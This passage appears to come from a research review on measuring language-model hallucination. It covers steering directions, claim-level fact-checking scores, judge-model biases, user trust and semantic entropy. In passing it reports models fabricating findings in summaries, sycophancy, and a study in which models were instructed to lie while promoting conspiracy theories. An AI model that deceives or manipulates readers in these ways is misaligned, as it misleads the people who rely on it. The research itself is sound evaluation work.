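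Without answer options, a model that doesn't give the correct year might write "1926", "probably the 1920s or 1930s" or "I don't know". A grader looking for the exact year would mark all three as not correct, but only the first is a confident unsupported claim. If accuracy falls from 87% to 71%, 16 more answers in every hundred are not correct, and anywhere from none to all of those 16 could be confident unsupported claims.

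The number of wrong assertions could even fall, because free text allows a model to abstain. On a 100-question test, a model that guessed 13 wrong letters with options might abstain on 25 questions without them and get only four wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 87% to 71%, while its wrong assertions would fall by more than two-thirds.

Wrong answers can also have support. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors from the multiple-choice part of their study, and in 33% of them the chatbot had found a different source with different details. In one example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, while English-language sources put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that repeats the English figure is marked wrong, even though the page it read supports its answer. The researchers did not classify the free-text errors this way, so the share there could be different.

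These studies also cannot link the drop in accuracy to positional error. Suzgun and colleagues rotated the position of the right answers, and Raman and colleagues shuffled the options. This makes the accuracy figures fairer, but it averages out the positional error that one would want to compare with the free-text answers.

### Steering a model in both formats

Paired questions show how answers change with the format. To find out whether one internal cause affects both formats, researchers have to change something inside the model and check both kinds of answer. Two studies from 2026 did this with steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it answers. Ji and colleagues used a similar method to make models express more doubt.

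Both used contrastive activation addition, which similarly finds the direction by comparing average activations for answers that show a behaviour with those for answers that do not. Adding the direction should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Three judge models scored 918 free-text answers from 0 to 10. For hallucination, 0 meant an accurate correction and 10 meant confident fabrication or acceptance of a false premise. People also scored 180 of the answers, and their scores agreed closely with the judges'.

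In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the models answered 24 open-ended prompts with that behaviour's direction subtracted, left out and added. One judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4. The hallucination direction represented making up unsupported information or accepting a false premise.

The table gives the average results. In the first column, a positive number means that steering made the model favour the answer showing the behaviour.

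| Behaviour | Gao: change with two options | Gao: change in free text (0–10) | Raj: free-text score with direction subtracted / absent / added (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 | 2.08 / 1.86 / 2.08 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 | 2.25 / 2.62 / 2.51 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 | 1.35 / 2.29 / 2.77 |

Hallucination and refusal changed by the same amount in Gao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but only hallucination changed in free text. Sycophancy rose only in free text. So a change in one format did not reliably predict a change in the other, even though the researchers used the same direction each time.

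The studies seem to disagree on hallucination. Raj's free-text score rose slightly whichever way the models were steered, although the same steering worked as intended in seven of eight cases on a separate two-choice test of common misconceptions. Model size may explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues' average includes a rise of 2.7 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and a rise of 0.3 in the 7-billion-parameter model, the latter not distinguishable from zero. Raj tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

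The steering strength also differed. Raj chose strengths intended to lower the model's scores by no more than three points on three ordinary benchmarks, whereas Gao and colleagues used fixed strengths from the published method and steered twice as strongly in free text as in multiple choice. The two studies also gave their judges different instructions and scales, and Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

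A rise in both directions could come from general damage to the model. Raj's steering lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by about ten points on average, and a model that reasons less well may make more false statements whichever way it is steered. Steering in random directions of the same size would have tested this, but Raj did that only on the multiple-choice questions, where it had almost no effect, and not on the open-ended prompts. The rise was also only 0.22 on a four-point scale, from 91 sets of answers, so it may be little more than noise. Five other sets were excluded because Llama 3.1 never stopped writing when steered towards hallucination.

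None of these directions was a positional distortion. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two options, the hallucination effect stayed about the same size, so it did not depend on the letters. Elsewhere in the study, they found other directions whose effects depended on which letter each option had.

They gave four models short descriptions of social behaviour to label as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the direction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If the direction represented expected behaviour, it should have pushed the models toward whichever letter now had that meaning. Instead, it mostly kept pushing them toward the old letter. Across the five new assignments, the push along the old letters was between 3.0 and 4.1, compared with 4.6 originally. The push along the meanings ranged from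 −1.0 to 2.2. When they varied the order of the rows, the effect followed the letter more than the place in the list.

The results varied by task and model. On average, the models also followed letters more than meaning in a test of logical relations between sentences, but they followed meaning more in a second test of social judgement. One of the four models, Qwen, often followed meaning where the others followed letters.

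These directions are effectively an artificial letter prior, and they seem to depend on the list of options. When Gao and colleagues built the direction from activations at the end of the description, before the model had read the options, the effect on letters fell by 98%. This supports the format view, but they did not test the original direction on prose, so its effect there is unknown.

### Damaging a model

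Another approach is to remove parts of a model. If a single fault could produce both errors, we might expect the damaged model to choose the same letter repeatedly in multiple choice and to make things up in free text.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models that each had 32 or 36. Attention layers move information between words. Removing them is called pruning, and developers use it to make models cheaper to run. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six points. On one science test, for example, Llama 3 8B fell from 81.5% to 80.6% with eight layers removed, and to 56.4% with 16 removed.

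Calibration often worsened before accuracy did. In the Mistral and Llama models, the gap between confidence and accuracy generally grew as layers were removed, even where accuracy barely changed. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that small changes inside the model can shift its confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. In the two Qwen models, however, calibration improved on tests of whether a text was positive or negative.

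Damage to a model can make its internal confidence less reliable without showing up in a test score. But all eight tests had fixed answers to choose from, so the study measured neither expressed confidence nor unsupported claims in free text. It also doesn't show how the models failed. With 16 layers removed, Mistral scored exactly 50.0% on film reviews that were either positive or negative. It could have answered at random or given the same answer every time, and only a tally of its answers (response-position entropy, on a lettered test) would distinguish the two.

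Some studies inspired by aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, have damaged language models and had them write free text. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time. They repeated this throughout five models of about a billion parameters each and collected 112,426 answers. A judge model checked every answer for symptoms adapted from a clinical test.

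Between 57% and 59% of the answers had at least one symptom. Some models kept repeating a phrase, drifted from the prompt or produced jargon-like strings. Damage to some components often left only punctuation or repeated short words. A reader would notice most of these failures at once. The invented investment fund in the PGGB example, by contrast, was fluent and stayed on topic.

The other answers, about four in ten, had no listed symptom. Some may have been fluent but false, but Roll and colleagues scored the language of the answers, not whether they were true, so we can't tell from their results. The setup also made broken text more likely, because the models were very small and always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. Among undamaged models, Ivgi and colleagues found that smaller ones repeated themselves while larger ones invented plausible answers. In a 7-billion-parameter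 model, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Studying invented answers therefore requires a larger model and a milder distortion.

### What carries over between formats

Knowledge clearly carries over when the answer options are removed, since the chatbots that knew more about the news did better in both formats. Mistaken associations probably carry over too. Lee's models appear to have treated formal writing as adult with and without labels, and Zhou and colleagues found that models gave similar answers about invented concepts in both formats. In one 13-billion-parameter model, a single hallucination direction affected both formats, a promising but narrow result.

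There is no comparable evidence for a preference for letters. The best artificial version of it nearly disappeared when its source came before the options, and the researchers did not test it in prose. The format view therefore remains a reasonable explanation of where positional errors come from. It explains multiple-choice performance in general less well, because under that view removing the options should let models give answers they already know, but their scores fell.

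With options, models scored about ten points or more above what blind guessing would allow, so much of what looks like guessing must draw on partial knowledge or on clues in the options. Some models noted that the answer was missing from the options but chose a letter anyway. This suggests that models can have doubts their chosen answers don't express, but the evidence is scattered cases without a count.

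### An experiment that would test the link

None of these studies applies a positional distortion and then counts confident unsupported claims in free-text answers. A direct test would apply one distortion to one model, give it the same questions with and without answer options, and measure positional error in the multiple-choice answers and unsupported claims in the free-text answers.

Gao and colleagues' letter-following directions are a good starting point for the distortion, because researchers can add them at several strengths without retraining the model. The letters used to build the direction should not match any particular meaning, or the direction will also affect the content of answers. Researchers could instead use the model that Kang and colleagues trained to fall back on B or C when a question was unfamiliar. The model should be large enough to keep writing normally under the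 distortion, and the report should count broken or endless answers instead of dropping them.

Each question must make sense without answer options and have a fixed set of evidence, so graders can decide whether it supports a claim. Some questions should be easy for the undistorted model and others beyond its knowledge. The instructions should allow "I don't know" in both formats. In the multiple-choice version, "I don't know" should be a separate reply rather than a fifth option, because a fifth option would change the positions being measured.

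**The positional measurement.** The model answers each question in four orders, so that each option appears once under each letter. For question i, the positional shift is

sᵢ = (share of orders in which the distorted model picks the favoured letter) − (the same share without the distortion)

A model that follows the content picks the favoured letter in one order out of four. If the distortion makes it pick that letter every time, sᵢ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

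**The free-text measurement.** The model answers the same question ten times without options. Graders who do not know which answers came from the distorted model mark each one for confident unsupported claims. The change is

uᵢ = (share of answers with such a claim under the distortion) − (the same share without it)

If two of the ten answers contain one before the distortion and five do afterwards, uᵢ is 0.3.

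Almost any interference can make a model less accurate, and a less accurate model will probably make more unsupported claims for that reason alone. The experiment therefore needs an equally accurate control. If the letter direction lowers free-text accuracy from 70% to 62%, for example, the researchers would find a strength at which a random direction also lowers it to 62%. They would then compare how often the two versions make confident unsupported claims instead of hedging or abstaining. If the letter direction leaves free-text accuracy at 70%, the undistorted model can serve as the control.

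Averages could rise in both formats for unrelated reasons. It would be stronger evidence of a link if the questions with the largest sᵢ also had the largest uᵢ. But question difficulty alone could produce this pattern, because a model's answers are easier to change on hard questions. So the researchers should calculate the correlation between sᵢ and uᵢ among questions that the undistorted model gets right about equally often.

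The test would have to be much larger than Raj's 24 prompts. It would need about 1,100 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of answers with a confident unsupported claim, at the 5% significance level. This estimate is for two independent sets of answers, and using the same questions in both conditions should reduce it.

If the letter direction produced more confident unsupported claims than the control, and did so on the same questions where it changed the letter choices, that would be direct evidence that a positional distortion can also cause unsupported claims in prose. If it changed only the letters, that would support the format view but wouldn't rule out the guessing view, which requires only that both errors have a shared trigger. The runs without the distortion could test for that trigger by showing whether both errors occur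 on the same questions. The researchers could also record the model's internal confidence on each question beforehand. If both errors were common where that confidence was low, and the free-text answers still contained no hedge, the problem would be at least partly in how the model expresses doubt.

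## How to tell whether a claim is supported

That experiment would depend on graders who can decide whether each claim in a free-text answer has support. Most current methods break the job into five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, either in a fixed document or by searching.
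4. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A grader would extract two claims from the sentence "Edith Marsh designed the library, the true heart of the town, in 1929": that Marsh designed the library and that she did so in 1929. The grader would drop the remark about the heart of the town. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers usually use language models to extract and judge them.

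### Precision and recall

Min and colleagues made this procedure popular with FActScore in 2023. It tests models on biographies and uses Wikipedia as the evidence. In the version that *IUQ* (2026) describes, software fetches the Wikipedia article, cuts it into passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each claim. GPT-4o then labels the claim correct or incorrect. The score is the answer's factual precision:

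precision = S / n

where n is the number of claims and S is the number with support.

Precision takes no account of what an answer leaves out. In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, along with SAFE, a program that checks each claim through Google searches. They also added a measure of recall. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer should contain, so they set a target number of supported claims, K. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas:

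recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

F1 is zero if no claim has support, and low if either precision or recall is low.

### Scoring a ten-claim answer

Suppose a chatbot writes a history of the town library, and a grader checks it against a file in the town archive.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931. | Supported |
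| Edith Marsh designed it. | Supported |
| It has one storey. | Supported |
| It is made of brick. | Supported |
| The entrance faces the street. | Supported |
| There are windows on both sides of the entrance. | Supported |
| It cost £4,000 to build. | No evidence found |
| A quarry owner paid for it. | No evidence found |
| It started with 3,000 books. | No evidence found |
| The mayor opened it before a crowd of 400. | Contradicted: the file notes that nobody held a ceremony |

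Six of the ten claims have support. A second chatbot writes only "The library opened in 1931. Edith Marsh designed it." Both of its claims have support. With K set to 8, the scores are:

| Measure | Ten-claim answer | Two-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Recall at 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| F1 at 8 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Number of unsupported claims | 4 | 0 |

The two-claim answer scores much higher on precision alone, so a developer could raise a model's score just by training it to write less. F1 reverses the ranking, but this depends heavily on the choice of K. With K set to 2, the short answer would have an F1 of 1 and the long one 0.75.

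Recall can also reward padding, since the ten-claim answer gets as much credit for a claim about the windows as for one about the architect. The two-claim answer is better for someone counting unsupported claims, because it has none. Recall measures how useful an answer is, so a combined score can rise while the number of unsupported claims stays the same or grows. A researcher interested in both usefulness and support should report the number of unsupported claims alongside the F1.

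### From a target number to a list of facts

Later methods have mostly kept the question sets and changed the scoring. VeriScore, for example, extracts only claims that a grader can verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) cites two other successors: VeriFastScore, a faster checker, and DnDScore, which restores missing context to claims before checking them.

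In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that K came from the median number of claims written by a group of models, so the target depends on the models under test. They replace K with a list of reference facts. For each prompt, they retrieve documents, use a language model to extract short factual statements from them, and remove near-duplicates. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers. If the archive file yielded eight reference facts and the ten-claim answer covered only four of them, its recall would be 0.50, and what it said about the windows would not raise that score.

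A judge model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The ratings become weights between 0 and 1:

weight = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (centrality − 1)/4

With α and β both set to one half, a fact rated 5 and 5 has a weight of 1, and a fact rated 2 and 1 has a weight of 0.125. If these were the only two facts, an answer that covered just the important one would have an ordinary recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 89%.

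Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies from FActScore, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 LongForm prompts. The table gives average percentages, first with all facts weighted equally. The last column is their ratio of claims to reference facts multiplied by the average number of facts.

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | Claims per LongFact answer |
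|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 60 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and for LongForm, where precision ran from 20% to 33% and recall stayed below 9%. It does not hold for LongFact, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini wrote by far the longest answers and had the highest recall and lowest precision. Models were generally better at covering the important facts than at covering the full list.

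At a precision of 14%, the other 86% of claims are unsupported but not necessarily false. For most unsupported claims, the judge found no evidence either way, and the evidence may have been thin. The documents yielded an average of about 11 reference facts per biography, while each answer contained roughly 30 to 40 claims. Kang and colleagues' automated checker rated 47% of the facts in a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B's biographies as true, but that older, smaller model is unlikely to be three times as accurate as Llama-3.1-70B. Precision figures are comparable only when the evidence and the judge are the same. The six models here are also all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

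### One document or everything available

The evidence a grader should consult depends on the task. A grader should check a summary only against the document it summarizes, because the reader will assume that each statement comes from that document. To check an answer to a general question, the grader can use any reliable source.

Language models' summaries of research papers often fail the narrower test. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined almost 5,000 summaries written by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

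*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes Claude's summary of a paper that Illingworth had co-written. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. It did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Because the claim was about what this paper had found, a grader would need to check it against the paper itself. A web search for "poetry boosts memory" might well turn up another study that supports the general idea, but that would not show that this paper had reported the finding.

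Searching the whole web can find support that a single document lacks, but it makes scores harder to reproduce because pages and search rankings change. For this reason, *IUQ* used only 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects had their own Wikipedia entries, and checked the answers against those entries. Sources can also disagree, as they did for the news chatbots. When they do, the verdict will depend on which page came up first, unless the checker follows the rule of precedence that Liu and colleagues recommend.

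### Contradicted, or just not found

FActScore gives the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the grader finds no evidence, such as a claim about the population of Freedonia. Jafari and colleagues record the two kinds separately. The difference between them is especially large in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), which compares generated stories about a person's life with that person's own records.

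In 2025, Renze used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 first-person entries about her life, one for each day of the year. Several OpenAI models wrote them from a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day. As far as the surviving logs show, the models did not receive her memoirs or other records. In July 2026, a language model compared the main scene in each entry with two memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and several smaller sources. Renze excluded the book and the ChatGPT logs because they could not corroborate stories that came from them.

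| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to tie the scene to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The same entries could give a headline figure of 96.7% or 5.2%. Renze calls the 96.7% a "verification failure" rate, because a scene might have happened without anyone writing it down. The invented material included children she does not have and ocean voyages she never made. But the auditing model also flagged as false some statements about her education that she confirmed were true. Most fact-checkers can't ask the subject to correct such errors.

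Two other language models each rechecked 60 days, and agreed with the original audit on whether a scene was verified in 95% and 98% of cases. Verified scenes were so rare that a grader who never used the label would agree about as often, and one of the two models never used it. The other model and the original audit marked four different days as verified between them, but both marked only one of those days. The recheck therefore supports the finding that verified scenes are rare, but gives little reason to trust the graders to recognise one.

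With all four verdicts, agreement fell to 63% for one rater and 82% for the other. Most disputes were about "weak" and "unverified". In one entry, the narrator recalls working 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. The records confirm the job but not the hours. The original audit verdict was "unverified", but both raters chose "weak". The verdicts differed because the instructions did not define what counted as a real setting.

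Renze also had newer models write the same 60 days from the same inputs. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any verified scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from Renze's records, with instructions to use only corroborated material and admit when it did not know, 10 of its 60 scenes were verified.

The graders in this comparison saw only excerpts from the records. They marked no scene as contradicted, even among the 60 original entries, where the first audit's rate would suggest about three. So graders can find few contradictions simply because they have less to read.

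These rates come from one person's life and from a task that practically required invention, since the models had to write personal memories with almost no information about the person. That makes them a poor guide to how often chatbots invent things when answering ordinary questions. The rates are still good evidence that counting only contradictions can miss most of the unsupported material.

### How splitting changes the score

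The same answer can get different scores depending on how a grader splits it into claims. In the library example, the grader could join two supported claims into "It is a one-storey brick building", which would lower precision from 6 out of 10 to 5 out of 9, or 0.56. Joining two unsupported claims into "A quarry owner paid the £4,000 cost" would raise it to 6 out of 9, or 0.67. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same program and instructions to split both models' answers. Even then, the program may treat a model that writes long, dense sentences differently from one that writes short ones.

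A claim can also change meaning when it stands alone. To check "It closed three years later", a grader needs to know what "it" refers to and when the three years began. If the splitter drops the hedge from "it may have had a second floor", the grader will count a confident error that was not in the answer. Dropping "the paper found that" from Illingworth's example would leave a general claim about poetry, which needs different evidence. Graders can reduce these errors by keeping the original sentence next to each claim.

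Splitting an answer into separate claims has a deeper problem when the answer tells a story. Many of Renze's entries placed real employers and real people in scenes that never happened. A claim-by-claim score would give credit for each real detail, even though the entry would leave a reader with a false memory of the day. Renze's audit avoided this by judging each scene as a whole, but it missed individual errors within scenes. When the relation between facts matters, such as cause or sequence, a grader should treat that relation as a claim too.

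### Errors made by judge models

Judge models also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues built ReFACT to measure how well models detect factual errors in scientific text. They took highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had Gemma 2 27B introduce an error into each. It negated a fact in 527 answers and swapped one term for another in 474. For instance, an answer about ageing mentioned the small chance that "your DNA" is copied wrongly when cells replicate, and the model changed this to "your RNA".

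Human annotators kept only the alterations that were coherent, relevant and false, a little under 60% of one batch. On a sample of 100, pairs of annotators agreed about 73% of the time, so a perfect score on the test may not be possible.

In one task, a model sees a question with one answer and decides whether the answer contains an error. In another, it compares two answers and decides which one contains the error. The F1 in the table combines the share of flagged answers that had an error with the share of erroneous answers that the model flagged. This differs from F1 at K. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

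| Model | One answer: accuracy | One answer: F1 | Two answers: accuracy | Two answers: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.53 and its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.60 when it had two answers to compare, even though it could look for the place where they differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that models compare answers superficially or trust text that reads coherently. However, with two answers, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose and GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose slightly.

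The models were also bad at finding the error. Wang and colleagues classified 5,826 failed attempts to point out a swapped term, and in about 61% the model had picked out something unrelated, often another scientific-sounding phrase. A judge can therefore correctly reject a claim without finding the error in it. Asking the judge to quote both the faulty words and the passage that refutes them would make such cases easier to catch.

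ReFACT probably understates what a good judge can do now. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the judges worked without outside evidence. In the five-step procedure, the judge checks a single claim against the relevant evidence, which is much easier. A model inserted the errors in ReFACT, so they may be harder or easier to notice than those chatbots make on their own.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. Suppose it catches a share c of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share f of the supported ones. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, then

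observed share = u × c + (1 − u) × f

If a judge flags 70% of unsupported claims (c) and 10% of supported ones (f), a model whose true rate of unsupported claims is 20% will appear to have a rate of 22%. A better model with a true rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 13%. The better model makes a quarter as many unsupported claims but appears to make more than half as many.

If people check a sample of the verdicts, researchers can estimate c and f and work backwards:

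u = (observed share − f) / (c − f)

For the better model, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 5%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both models' answers. That may not be true if one model writes more persuasively, so the checked sample should include answers from both.

### Position bias in the judge

A judge model that compares two answers may also favour one position. When Labruna and colleagues had Gemma pick the more persuasive of two Reddit replies, it favoured the second. It was right for only 30.2% of the pairs when the better reply came first, so it can have been right in both orders for at most 30.2%. Its average accuracy of about 56% does not reveal this bias, and a researcher who always put the better reply second would have thought it a good judge.

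The usual remedy for a judge's preference for one position is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs undecided, but those pairs show where order affects the judge's verdict. Randomizing the order alone would remove the bias from the average but leave many individual verdicts wrong. Position preference might also explain part of GPT-4o's drop on ReFACT, though confirming that would require a breakdown by order.

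Checking one claim at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the labels can still affect the judge's verdict. Suppose the labels are "supported", "contradicted" and "not supported", in that order. A judge that tends to pick the last label when unsure will mark some claims "not supported" for reasons unrelated to the text being checked. The effect is probably small for a strong judge with clear evidence, because recent models show little position bias when they know the correct answer. It could matter more when the evidence is vague, and researchers can test for it by changing the order of the labels.

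Any experiment on whether a positional distortion leads to unsupported claims needs a grader that is either a separate model without the distortion or a person. If the distorted model graded its own answers, a preference for one verdict could look like a rise in unsupported claims.

### Whether fluent answers mislead people

Human graders have a different weakness, since style affects what they believe. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Because the two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, the comparison does not show how much each affected the ratings.

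Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was while it gave people false health information, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

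Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a warning icon, an optional verification button or a button they had to click to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the option checked the information. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so checking may not have caused their lower trust.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that a warmer chatbot made people agree more often with its wrong answers. Some participants always checked the chatbot's claims and others never did, even though everyone had fact-checking tools. Consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy.

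Politeness did not have this effect in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, where Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. Politeness, warmth, eloquence and a conversational style are different things, so results for one may not apply to the others.

In a larger study of deliberate persuasion, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, and debunking was not consistently more effective. People who talked to the model promoting the theory rated it as more informative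 and trusted AI more than those who talked to the model debunking it. Later corrections reversed the change in beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

Lying on instruction is different from a chatbot making something up by accident, but in both cases the reader's impression of an answer is a poor measure of its support. Splitting the answer into claims also helps here, because it removes most of the style that could impress the reader. A person who sees "The library cost £4,000 to build" next to a page from the archive is more likely to notice that the page does not mention the cost.

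## How to tell whether a model is confident

Checking a claim against sources can show that it is unsupported, but not how confident the model was in it. Researchers have four main ways to assess confidence. They can estimate the model's internal confidence from its token probabilities or from how far its answers agree when the question is repeated. They can measure its expressed confidence by asking it to rate its confidence as a number or by judging how assertive its wording is.

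The four can give very different results for the same answer. Suppose a model is asked when the town library opened, and it gives 1908 a probability of 60%, 1912 a probability of 30%, and 1931, the right year, 10%. It writes "The library opened in 1908." For simplicity, assume this sentence is six tokens, with a probability of 60% for the year and 99% for each of the others.

| Measure | Confidence | Where the figure comes from |
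|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.91 | Average over the six tokens |
| Agreement | 0.60 | Six of ten repeated answers give 1908 |
| Stated number | 0.95 | The model replies "95%" when asked how sure it is |
| Wording | 1.00 | The sentence contains no hedge |

### Token probability

Token probabilities need the least computation of any measure because the model already computes them as it generates an answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists what common methods require. A score based on token probabilities takes one run of the model, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true, takes two. Methods that measure agreement among repeated answers take one run per answer, and some need a second model to compare the answers.

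The raw probability of a free-text answer depends heavily on its length. Five tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 59%, but twenty such tokens have only 12%, although each token is equally probable. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the library sentence its score of 0.91. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has some practical success but little theoretical justification. Averaging also obscures a low probability on the one token that matters. If the year had a probability of only 10%, the sentence would still score 0.68.

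Differences in wording can also make a confident model look uncertain. A model that is certain the library opened in 1931 might divide its probability evenly between "The library opened in 1931", "It opened in 1931" and "1931". Each answer then has a probability of only about a third, even though all three give the same date.

Training a model to be an assistant also distorts its probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues found. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after this training. On MMLU, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Putting the question in chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B, it grew from 6 points to 42.

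### Agreement across repeated answers

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, deals with the problem of wording by counting meanings instead of sentences. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers, sampled at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
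3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy:

semantic entropy = −(P₁ ln P₁ + … + Pₘ ln Pₘ)

Here P₁ to Pₘ are the probabilities of the m groups. If the developer does not release token probabilities, researchers can use each group's share of the answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

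Suppose ten answers about the library split 6, 3 and 1 between 1908, 1912 and 1931. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. If ten answers gave ten different years, the semantic entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten gave 1931 but each was worded differently, the semantic entropy would be zero, while an entropy based on exact wording would still be 2.30.

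This is the formula for response-position entropy without the division by log k, applied to many answers to one question instead of one answer to each of many questions. The highest possible score rises with the number of answers sampled. It is 1.61 for five answers that are all different and 2.30 for ten, so scores from different sample sizes are not directly comparable.

Semantic entropy also describes the question as a whole, so it is the same for every answer. In the library example, it is 0.90 whether the user sees 1908 or 1931. That value is a reason to distrust the answer, but it does not help in choosing a better one, and here the rarest answer is correct.

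In one example from the study, Llama 2 70B gave a different function for the protein STARD10 in each answer. STARD10 carries fats between membranes, but the model described it as regulating the cell's internal skeleton in one answer, a step in the division of reproductive cells in another, and the breakdown of fats in a third. Each answer was fluent and specific, and the warning sign was that they disagreed.

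The original results are now mostly of historical interest. They came from 30 combinations of question sets and models, which were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each method's score is the chance that it rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

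A later test was much less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for the best run of a method that combines it with 30 other features. The paper is promoting the combined method, so its comparison is not neutral. Still, the result suggests that 0.79 may not hold for other models and questions.

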